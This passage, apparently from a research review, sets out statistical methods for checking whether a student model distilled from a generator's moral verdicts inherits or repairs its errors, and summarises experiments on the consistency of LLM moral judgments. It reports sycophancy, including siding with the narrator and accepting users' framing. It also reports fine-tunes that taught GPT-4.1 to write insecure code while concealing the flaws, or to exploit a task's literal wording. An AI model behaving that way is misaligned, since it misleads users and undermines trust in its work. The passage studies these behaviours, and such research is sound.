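Cacioli's results have the same pattern. Among the Llama questions that the older version answered correctly at most twice in ten tries, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those it answered correctly at least eight times, 105 got worse and none improved. Regression to the mean contributes to this, and a score near zero also has little room to fall. But Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 got worse at law, and regression to the mean would not concentrate the losses in a different subject for each family.

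### Errors on the same cases

Repair rates count only verdicts that cross the 50 percent line, so they miss other changes that a correlation would include. For each case, the evaluator measures the share of wrong answers from the generator and from the student, then correlates the two shares across cases. If the student has inherited the generator's errors, the correlation should be high.

Sampling noise lowers it, however. The psychologist Charles Spearman devised the standard remedy, the correction for attenuation:

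corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(generator's reliability × student's reliability)

Reliability here is the correlation between error rates from two separate batches of the same model's answers. In the 100-case example, the generator's reliability with ten answers per case is 0.75. The observed correlation between a perfect copy's error rates and the generator's would therefore be only 0.75, and correcting for reliability raises it to 1.

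| Student | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Stable errors | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 0.75 | 1.00 | 30 | −0.21 |
| Averages completely | 0.87 | 1.00 | 30 | −0.30 |
| Repairs ten stable errors | 0.55 | 0.76 | 20 | −0.16 |

The last column shows the earlier measure of overall leniency, again for a generator that wrongly tends to clear the narrator on all 30 difficult cases. Negative numbers mean too little blame.

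A corrected correlation near 1 between the student's and the generator's signed errors suggests that the student has inherited the generator's error profile, meaning the two go wrong on the same cases. It doesn't show that the errors are equally large. Suppose a generator rates blame from 0 to 10 and is on average two points too lenient, more on some cases and less on others. A student that rates every case two points higher than the generator removes the average leniency, but the correlation is still 1. The evaluator therefore also has to report the mean signed error, separately for groups such as actions and omissions.

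A high correlation can also arise without inheritance, because the same cases are difficult for different models. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate the teaching in transcripts of mathematics lessons. The models' ratings were more closely related to each other than to those of trained human observers. A useful baseline is the corrected correlation between the generator and the student before training. If it was already 0.9, a value of 0.95 afterwards is little evidence of what the student learned from the generator.

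The corrected correlation is itself uncertain, and chance can push it above 1. If both reliabilities are 0.2, the correction multiplies any error in the observed correlation by five. Reliability was at least 0.966 in Cacioli's data, partly because the models were always right or always wrong on so many questions. Close moral cases will usually need more answers to reach that level.

### Cases, wordings, models and samples

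All these calculations treat a model's answers as varying only from sample to sample. Answers also vary with the wording of the question, and a student may do better in one wording and worse in another. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and clinical tests, measures several such sources at once. It divides the total variation in scores into variance components, one for each factor and one for each interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For a student and its generator, the most relevant are:

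- Model: one model is right more often across all cases and wordings.
- Model × case: the student does better than the generator on some cases and worse on others. Repairs and breakages belong here.
- Model × wording: the student does better mainly in certain wordings, perhaps those used in training.
- Case × wording: a wording changes the verdict on some cases but not others.
- Sample: answers differ even when the model, case and wording stay the same.

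To separate the last component from the others, the evaluator has to ask each question more than once in each wording.

Once the components are known, a decision study predicts how precise a different test would be. For one model, the formula that Messing gives reduces to

variance of the average score = case/N + wording/V + (case × wording)/(N·V) + sample/(N·V·R)

for N cases, V wordings and R answers to each. Suppose the four components are 0.05, 0.001, 0.02 and 0.15. The evaluator could then spend 1,000 answers in several ways:

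| Cases | Wordings | Answers per wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 2.8 points |

Wording is by far the smallest component, but adding cases does not reduce it, so the standard error cannot fall below 3.2 points with a single wording. Comparing two models on the same wordings is less vulnerable because any effect a wording has on both models cancels, leaving only the model × wording interaction.

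Messing's own data led to similar advice about the models that judge answers. In the safety ratings, disagreements between judges about particular items made up 44 percent of the variance. The standard design used one judge and one wording. Using three of each, without repetition, cut the standard error by 49 percent but required nine times as many judgments. Using five wordings and eight repetitions with the same three judges cut it by a further 3 percent but required 120 times as many judgments as the standard design. The usual 95 percent intervals, which ignore these sources of variance, contained the target value only 80 percent of the time for safety ratings and 49 percent of the time for ratings of political ideology.

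The percentages don't carry over to other tests. When Messing analysed the same safety ratings on a logistic scale, the share due to judges' disagreements about items rose from 44 to 87 percent. A developer who wants to know which component dominates should run a pilot. Messing recommends at least 30 cases, two wordings and three repetitions, or 180 calls.

Hardy and Kim applied the method to errors instead of scores. They compared each model's rating of a lesson with how much the teacher's pupils had learned, and divided the squared difference among its sources. The choice of model accounted for 7 percent of the variation and the choice of prompt for 2 percent. They estimated that a developer could reliably change 15 percent by choosing a model or prompt, including the smaller interactions involving those choices. Larger shares came from combinations, such as a particular model rating a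 particular aspect of a particular lesson (19 percent).

The study ran each combination only once, so the remaining 24 percent mixes sampling noise with the interaction of all the factors. With only three prompts, the 95 percent interval for the prompt's effect runs from 0 to 58 percent. The typical estimate is small, but the data can't rule out a large effect.

The analysis is more informative about shared bias when it keeps the sign of the errors. Keeping the sign raised the share of error due to the lesson and the aspect of teaching, regardless of model or prompt, from 4 to 12 percent. The models often erred in the same direction on the same lesson, even when the size of the error differed. Combining the models didn't help, and agreement with pupils' learning often got worse, whether Hardy and Kim weighted the models by their knowledge of teaching or counted only unanimous ratings.

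Variance components have a blind spot, because an error of the same size on every case does not vary. If a generator is two points too lenient in every case and wording, those two points belong to the overall mean and appear in none of the components. Potash avoided this by measuring the mean separately. After removing wording noise from the gap between a model's direct and implied probabilities, with the same kind of correction as for squared bias, Potash split the persistent gap that remained:

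persistent gap² = direction² + spread²

Direction is the average gap over all questions, and spread is how much the gap varies between them. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a persistent gap of 0.35 on the log-odds scale, with a direction of 0.14 and a spread of 0.32, so most of its inconsistency was specific to particular questions. Splitting a student's signed errors the same way would separate its overall leniency from the rest of its error.

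### Margins of error

Answers to the same case resemble each other, so fifty answers to each of 100 cases provide less evidence than 5,000 independent answers would. In the running example, treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for the generator's accuracy, but the correct figure for a claim about new cases is 2.4 points.

The simplest way to get a correct interval is to bootstrap over cases. The evaluator draws 100 cases at random from the 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each, and recalculates the repair rate or squared bias. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results is the interval. Versions of the same dilemma, such as the two about the injured deer, should be drawn together.

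A claim about only these 100 cases has to account for fewer sources of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from generating different answers to the same question and noise from sampling the questions. A developer who cares only whether a student corrected its errors on a fixed list of cases needs to account for just the first kind. Claiming that the student corrects errors of that type requires accounting for both.

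The comparison should also be paired, by subtracting the two models' results case by case before averaging. This largely removes the effect of cases that are hard for both models. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions. Two models that each solve about half of them must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

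Repetition helped much less in Messing's tests than in Wang's, but the two results are compatible. Messing estimated average scores, where differences between cases or judges often dominate. Wang compared similar models on the same questions. This pairing removed much of the variation between cases, and most of what remained was usually sampling noise. Comparing a student with its generator is closer to what Wang did.

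Training adds another source of chance. Suppose a developer trains five students that differ only in random seed, and they repair 20, 22, 24, 28 and 36 percent of the generator's stable errors. The average is 26 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 18 to 34. That interval reflects only the variation between training runs on one set of cases. To include both sources of variation, the bootstrap has to resample students as well as cases.

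Claims that a bias is unchanged need a different test. Suppose the student's mean signed error differs from the generator's by 0.01, with a standard error of 0.03. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the bias could easily have changed by 0.05 in either direction. In an equivalence test, the developer decides beforehand which changes are too small to matter, such as those below 0.03. The developer may then call the bias unchanged only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.03 and 0.03. Here the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.06, so the test fails. With a standard error of 0.01, it would run from −0.006 to 0.026, and the test would succeed.

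Potash estimated a persistent gap of 0.00 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and only the second was clearly above zero. But the interval for Opus reached 0.14, so its persistent gap could have been as large as GPT's. Potash therefore does not treat the zero as evidence that Opus is better in this respect.

### How few stable errors a test contains

If the generator is stably wrong on 15 percent of a test's 200 moral cases, the repair rate depends on only 30 cases. A student that repairs six of them has a repair rate of 20 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 10 to 37 percent. If it repairs none, the true rate could still be close to 10 percent.

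To estimate a repair rate of 20 percent to within five points either way, the developer would need about 250 stable errors, or more than 1,600 cases. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that rate from a resampling baseline of 7 percent, the developer would need only about 100 stable errors, or around 700 cases. If the developer wants to test omission errors and isolated errors separately, each group needs about 100 stable errors.

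Small tests can still settle some questions. In the earlier example, the student repaired six of 12 isolated errors and one of 18 omission errors. The true repair rate could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent for isolated errors and from 1 to 26 percent for omission errors. Yet if the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one test in 100. The developer could fairly conclude that the student repaired the two groups at different rates, but not that its omission bias was unchanged.

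Screening finds enough stable errors with fewer answers than testing every case thoroughly. The developer can ask the generator five times about each of several thousand candidate cases, keep those where most answers are wrong, and confirm them with 25 fresh answers each. The developer can then use the confirmed errors to estimate the repair rate much more precisely. Estimating the breakage rate also requires a random sample of the cases that the generator gets right, and overall accuracy has to be measured on an unscreened set.

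## What have experiments on language models' moral judgments shown?

Averaging can raise a student's score only to the extent that its generator's verdicts vary. Many recent models usually give the same verdict when someone repeats a moral question word for word. Their verdicts change more often when the story or the task changes. Experiments have also found that training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgment, and that some kinds of fine-tuning make it less consistent.

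### Repeating the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured sampling noise by asking four models for 15 verdicts on each of 200 Reddit dilemmas, at a temperature of 0.4. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. The measure was normalized entropy:

NE = −(1 / log K) · Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here K is the number of possible verdicts (five) and pₖ is the share of the 15 answers that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. One dissenting answer in 15 gives 0.15, and a 70 to 30 split gives 0.38.

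Noise averaged 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek was about as noisy as a model that gives one dissenting answer on every story. GPT-4.1 was about as noisy as a model that gives one on roughly a quarter of the stories.

The three-run test on the full collection limits how much averaging could improve accuracy, because a single answer is at most as likely to differ from the model's most common verdict as three answers are to disagree with one another. A majority vote over unlimited runs could therefore raise GPT-4.1's accuracy by at most about four percentage points and DeepSeek's by at most about 13, and gains that large would require every minority answer to be wrong.

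Newer models also differ in how noisy they are. Huang asked three of them the same moral questions again after several days or weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8 percent of the time and a Claude Haiku model 97.5 percent, but GPT-5.6-Luna only 85.6 percent. Luna's changes cancelled out, as expected from sampling noise, and its average stance on the dilemmas moved by just 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1.

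For comparison, when people in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* rated six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, an average of 14 percent switched sides.

### Changing the story or the task

In the story about the cup of tea, three of the four models originally found no one at fault. When the researchers kept the events the same but replaced the narrator's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. One called him "judgmental and unsupportive". Across all the stories, adding this kind of self-defence made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator.

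Changing the task had large effects too. The standard instructions asked for a verdict and then an explanation. The researchers also tried asking for the explanation first, moving the same instructions into the system prompt (a separate field developers use to instruct a model), and giving the model only the story, without asking for a verdict. The table compares the resulting changes with the noise in repeated answers.

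| Model | Three identical runs disagree | New point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 | 9.8% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |

The last three columns probably overstate how much the task matters for a typical story. They come from 100 stories chosen so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, and those verdicts are the hardest to change. The last column also depends on another model, which sorted free-form advice into verdicts. Two human annotators sorted a sample of this advice and chose the same verdict only 66 percent of the time, though they agreed 89 percent of the time on whether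 the advice blamed the narrator.

Even so, the changes mostly favored the narrator. Models blamed only the narrator in 38.2 percent of their standard verdicts, but in 9.2 percent of their free-form responses. Across all the task changes, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 went the other way. A developer who turned free-form advice into training labels would train the student on lenient judgments, and collecting more answers to each story would not make those judgments stricter.

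### Instant and thinking modes

Many models can now either answer immediately or reason first. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared the two modes in five models, collecting three answers per mode to each of 100 scenarios. Within each mode, a model's three yes-or-no verdicts differed on at most seven scenarios. That rate is low, but three of the five models ran at temperature zero, which would have suppressed some of the variation.

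Thinking changed the majority verdict on 1 percent of the scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer, compared with 2,639 for Qwen, so Claude's verdicts may have been stable only because it did so little thinking.

The models' stated reasons were less stable than their verdicts. Madur asked each model which ethical framework it had used, such as utilitarianism or deontology (the view that some acts are right or wrong regardless of their results). The stated framework varied across the three answers on 4 to 22 scenarios, and thinking changed the most common one on 9 to 19 percent of scenarios. A student trained on a generator's explanations may therefore have more noise to average away than one trained only on its verdicts.

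Thinking barely changed the models' agreement over all 100 scenarios, which went from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the 21 scenarios where their instant verdicts had differed, the average number of agreeing pairs of models, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Some of that rise is regression to the mean, because Madur selected these scenarios for their disagreement in instant mode, and new disagreements on the other scenarios apparently offset most of the gain. The scenarios had no reference verdicts, so the comparison cannot show whether thinking corrected any errors.

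Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models and found that these models also changed their verdicts when the task changed, in 19.4 percent of cases. In the three models whose reasoning was visible, they looked for passages where a model checked or reconsidered its conclusion. When a model did this under all three versions of the task, its verdicts agreed across the versions 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when it never did. Different models tended to check themselves on the same stories, which suggests that hard cases lead to both checking and unstable verdicts, so the checking may not have caused the instability.

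*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) illustrates how using a single wording can make noise or refusals look like a moral view. An earlier study had suggested that reasoning models are more willing to divert the runaway trolley in the trolley problem, so that it kills one person instead of several. The 2026 paper tested several wordings, and on some of them all four models favoured diverting the trolley almost every time. The models differed mainly in how often they refused or hesitated on the other wordings.

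The footbridge version, where someone has to push a person to their death to stop the trolley, showed a real difference between reasoning models and the others. Reasoning models endorsed the push in 43 to 71 percent of answers when the wording described the scenario, and the other models never did. The original wording had understated this gap about tenfold, perhaps because it triggered refusals. Repeating that wording thousands of times would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

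### Contradictions within one ethical school

Some of the variation between wordings could be legitimate if each wording leads a model to apply a different moral theory. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to rule this out by checking whether models contradict themselves within a single theory. They wrote three prompts for each combination of four scenarios and three ethical schools, and ran each prompt once on three fairly small open models. They then used Gemini and human annotators to translate the answers into formal logic, and checked pairs of answers for conflicts.

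The highest rate of conflict came from a scenario about a woman with late-stage dementia. Every morning she asks where her husband is, and her child says he is at the grocery store, although he died five years ago. In the prompts written from a deontological standpoint, 7 of the 9 pairs of answers (78 percent) conflicted. Across all four scenarios, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted for deontology and 7 of 36 for utilitarianism.

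These rates are hard to compare with the others because the prompts were not really equivalent. One prompt included an argument that the lie breaks a universal duty to be truthful, and then the question of whether this was morally correct. Another included the same question after an argument that telling the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The prompts differed in both the act they described and the argument they gave against it.

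The test also counts some fairly small differences as conflicts. Llama's answer to the first prompt made the morality of the lie depend on motivations and consequences, while its answer to the second made the decision depend on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues treat these as logically misaligned, but many readers would see two versions of the same hedged view. With only one answer per prompt, the study also can't show how many conflicts would have occurred if the wording had stayed the same. It is a reason to test models on closely related cases, but weak evidence about how noisy their verdicts are.

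### More consistent without better judgment

The clearest evidence that consistency and validity can diverge comes from a Google DeepMind experiment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested whether a model that learns to argue well about moral dilemmas also learns to judge them well.

The researchers used a large model to extract dilemmas from the novels *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and to encode each dilemma's two competing duties in formal logic. A solver then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, which left 156 dilemmas. They paired each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, making 780 prompts.

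The researchers trained a small version of Gemma 4, usually called a 4B model because it has roughly four billion effective parameters. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then compared every pair in both orders and chose the better one. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training made the winning kinds of argument more likely. The reward applied only to the visible answer, not to the reasoning before it, a setup the researchers call masked thinking.

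The judge, an untrained model, was reasonably good at picking the arguments people preferred, so the reward tracked something people recognise as good argument. On pairs that people had rated, its choice often changed when the arguments were swapped, including in 23 percent of the pairs where people had a strong preference. When it chose the same argument in both orders, it agreed with strong human preferences 93 percent of the time, but it did little better than chance where people were nearly undecided.

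It also favoured a confident style. In the second pass through the dilemmas, the model's answers contained "must" and "should" 24 to 49 percent more often than in the first, depending on the framework, and "because" less often.

The researchers then tested the model on material it had not trained on. They compared it with the original model, and with the original model given four worked examples in its prompt. Some of these examples were random, and others specifically demonstrated the desired behaviour.

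| | Before training | After training | Four random examples | Four targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

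The first row covers 680 ambiguous dilemmas, where training halved the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the options. The next three rows come from 1,391 posts asking for advice. To measure sycophancy, the researchers presented each conflict from both sides and counted how often the model agreed with the narrator both times. Training barely changed this bias. Like the paired versions of the deer case, the test detects a shared bias without a verdict on who was right.

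Accuracy on fables, the only test with a clear answer key, fell by 3.1 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.5 to 4.8). Each fable had five options. The fall could reflect more stable errors, more noise or both.

The increase in framing acceptance is small, and its absolute level is uncertain. The model scored its own answers on this measure. The rate also rose when a larger Gemma model scored the same answers, from 54.3 to 58.6 percent, but the two models used very different standards for what counts as acceptance.

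De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the decisiveness and the pliability have the same cause. A model rewarded for reaching a verdict has to start from a premise, and the user's is the easiest to use. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results with worked examples. With four examples in its prompt, the original model became even more decisive and much more likely to accept the user's framing.

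The targeted examples reduced sycophancy from 45.3 to 26.8 percent. Random examples did not, so the benefit came from what the targeted ones demonstrated. But this outside guidance also made other answers worse. The model called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, compared with 5 before. There was no matching test on fables.

Two further training runs checked whether the result depended on particular design choices. One also rewarded the model's reasoning, and the other used artificial dilemmas instead of literary ones. Both runs kept the improvement in order consistency to within about one percentage point, but they were more sycophantic than the main run, by 3.7 and 4.6 points. Rewarding the reasoning recovered 2.1 points of the lost accuracy on fables, but the model was still less accurate on them than before training, and it accepted users' framing another 5.8 points more often.

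The improvement in consistency was also limited to the model's role as an adviser. When the trained model acted as a judge and compared human-written arguments, its preference changed with their order 38.5 percent of the time, up from 29.9 percent before training. A developer who tested only one role would miss that training had opposite effects on consistency in the two roles.

This result may not fully carry over to distilled verdicts, because the model learned from its own preferences between arguments, not from another model's verdicts. The experiment measured order effects, a form of wording variation, but did not measure sampling noise separately. The tests ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the changed verdicts may have been sampling noise. The researchers also trained only one small model, once per configuration, so their confidence intervals don't cover the variation between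 training runs. The experiment shows that a model can become much more consistent on one measure while its judgment stays the same or gets worse, but not how often distillation has that effect.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar divergence between consistency and accuracy within models' reasoning. Models that stayed with one ethical framework as they reasoned were about two percentage points more accurate than those that switched, though the difference was often not statistically significant. But when the researchers forced models to keep to one framework, accuracy fell by seven points. The correlation probably arose because easy cases lead to both steady reasoning and correct answers. Forcing consistency may have removed useful changes of perspective, much as a weighted sum can discard a judge's valid exceptions.

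### Fine-tuning that strengthens a bias

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, came closer to measuring both kinds of error. They studied the Knobe effect, the tendency to see a side effect as more intentional when it is harmful than when it is beneficial. In one of their scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, even though he knows it will kill babies, because he doesn't care. People tend to say that he killed them intentionally, but they are less inclined to call a good side effect intentional when the person cared about it just as little.

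The researchers compared models before and after their developers fine-tuned them to follow instructions. In each of 283 runs, each version rated intentionality from 0 to 10 in 80 scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with beneficial ones. The size of the bias is the difference between the average ratings for the harmful and beneficial scenarios. The spread is the standard deviation of each average across runs.

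| Model | Bias, before → after | Spread, harmful | Spread, beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 → 1.60 | 0.62 → 0.35 | 0.62 → 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 → 1.67 | 0.59 → 0.28 | 0.62 → 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 → 3.83 | 0.62 → 0.43 | 0.62 → 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 → 6.07 | 0.86 → 0.19 | 1.30 → 1.76 |

In the first three models, fine-tuning made the ratings steadier and the bias much stronger. Averaging cannot easily explain the stronger bias, because averaging numerical ratings does not change their mean. The fine-tuning must have changed the models' typical ratings.

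The pattern is less consistent in the largest model, whose ratings of beneficial side effects became more variable. Its ratings of harmful side effects became less variable, but partly because they averaged 9.83 out of 10, which left little room to vary. In a smaller Gemma model with two billion parameters, the bias rose from about zero to 3.08 and neither set of ratings became less variable. Bias therefore rose every time a model was fine-tuned, but noise fell only some of the time.

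Raimondi and colleagues also found a way to remove the Knobe effect without new labels, though philosophers disagree about whether the effect is a mistake. They ran a fine-tuned model but replaced its activations at one layer with the original model's activations there. This cut the bias to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and 0.03 in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. Average scores on four general tests fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, although Mistral lost almost ten points on a test of truthfulness. The altered model would also show zero bias if it gave every scenario the same rating, so these results alone do not prove that its judgment improved.

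This was general fine-tuning by the models' developers, not distillation of moral verdicts. Still, a developer who measured only run-to-run variation in Llama or Mistral would have seen an improvement and missed the growing bias.

### Fine-tuning that adds noise

Training can also make a model contradict itself more. In their main experiment, Graham and colleagues asked models 175 questions that were short, clear and either high-stakes or easy to answer. One was whether someone who finds a lost wallet may keep the $200 inside and post the wallet back. Each model answered every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the answers so that no one could sincerely hold answers from two different groups.

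The researchers measured the spread of answers as an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two incompatible views. Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. A version of GPT-4.1 that had been fine-tuned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws averaged about 2.4. It gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was.

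Other fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 were also less consistent than ordinary models, by varying amounts. Some were trained on examples of exploiting a task's literal wording, on facts matching Hitler's biography, or on politically slanted answers about economics. Two of the least consistent had also become worse at mathematics, so a general loss of ability may explain part of their inconsistency. But others contradicted themselves without getting worse at mathematics.

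Most of the added variation was sampling noise. In a smaller test, the researchers asked 20 factual questions neutrally and with two irrelevant cues, such as a promised tip or a threat. Wherever a model's answers varied appreciably, they varied several times as much when the same framing was repeated as they did between framings. With the Reddit dilemmas, by contrast, rewording a dilemma usually changed the answers more than repeating it did.

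Training on longer, reasoned answers made three of the fine-tuned models more consistent, but still less consistent than ordinary models. Mixing an equal amount of harmless data into the economics training data restored normal consistency, although the researchers ran only a few trials.

These results suggest a risk in fine-tuning a student only on moral verdicts, which is also narrow training. The student could correct some of its generator's stable errors but also become noisier, which would hide the corrections in its single-answer score. The comparison is imperfect because only 30 of the 175 questions were about clear-cut values, and most of the fine-tunes taught GPT-4.1 to behave in ways that its earlier training had discouraged. Verdicts from a generator whose judgments mostly match the student's would conflict less with the student's earlier training.

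Ordinary distillation may instead reduce noise. In Cui and Pei's experiments with small language models, students' answers varied noticeably less than their teachers'. A developer therefore has to resample the student to find out whether noise has fallen or risen.

### Students trained on moral verdicts

Few if any published experiments train a student on a generator's moral verdicts and report both the change in sampling noise and the correction of stable errors. The closest studies cover parts of the question.

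*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) trained a model on moral labels that no human supplied. The researchers labeled 4,000 examples using ICM, a method that looks for a set of labels that fit together. They trained a first model on those labels, had it label the remaining data, and trained a final model on all the data. The final model judged 71.3 to 75.4 percent of new cases correctly, close to the accuracy of a model trained on human labels.

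That is a good result for a system with no human labels, but accuracy alone does not show whether the two models make the same kinds of error, or whether the final model improved on the labels it learned from.

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes distillation in the usual sense, in which a smaller student model learns to reproduce the reasoning and decision that a strong teacher model writes for each moral scenario. The training objective also rewards the student when its reasoning is close in meaning to the teacher's. This could help the student learn a general way of judging and ignore the teacher's occasional errors. But if the teacher's reasoning consistently leads to the same wrong verdict, the student is rewarded for copying that reasoning.
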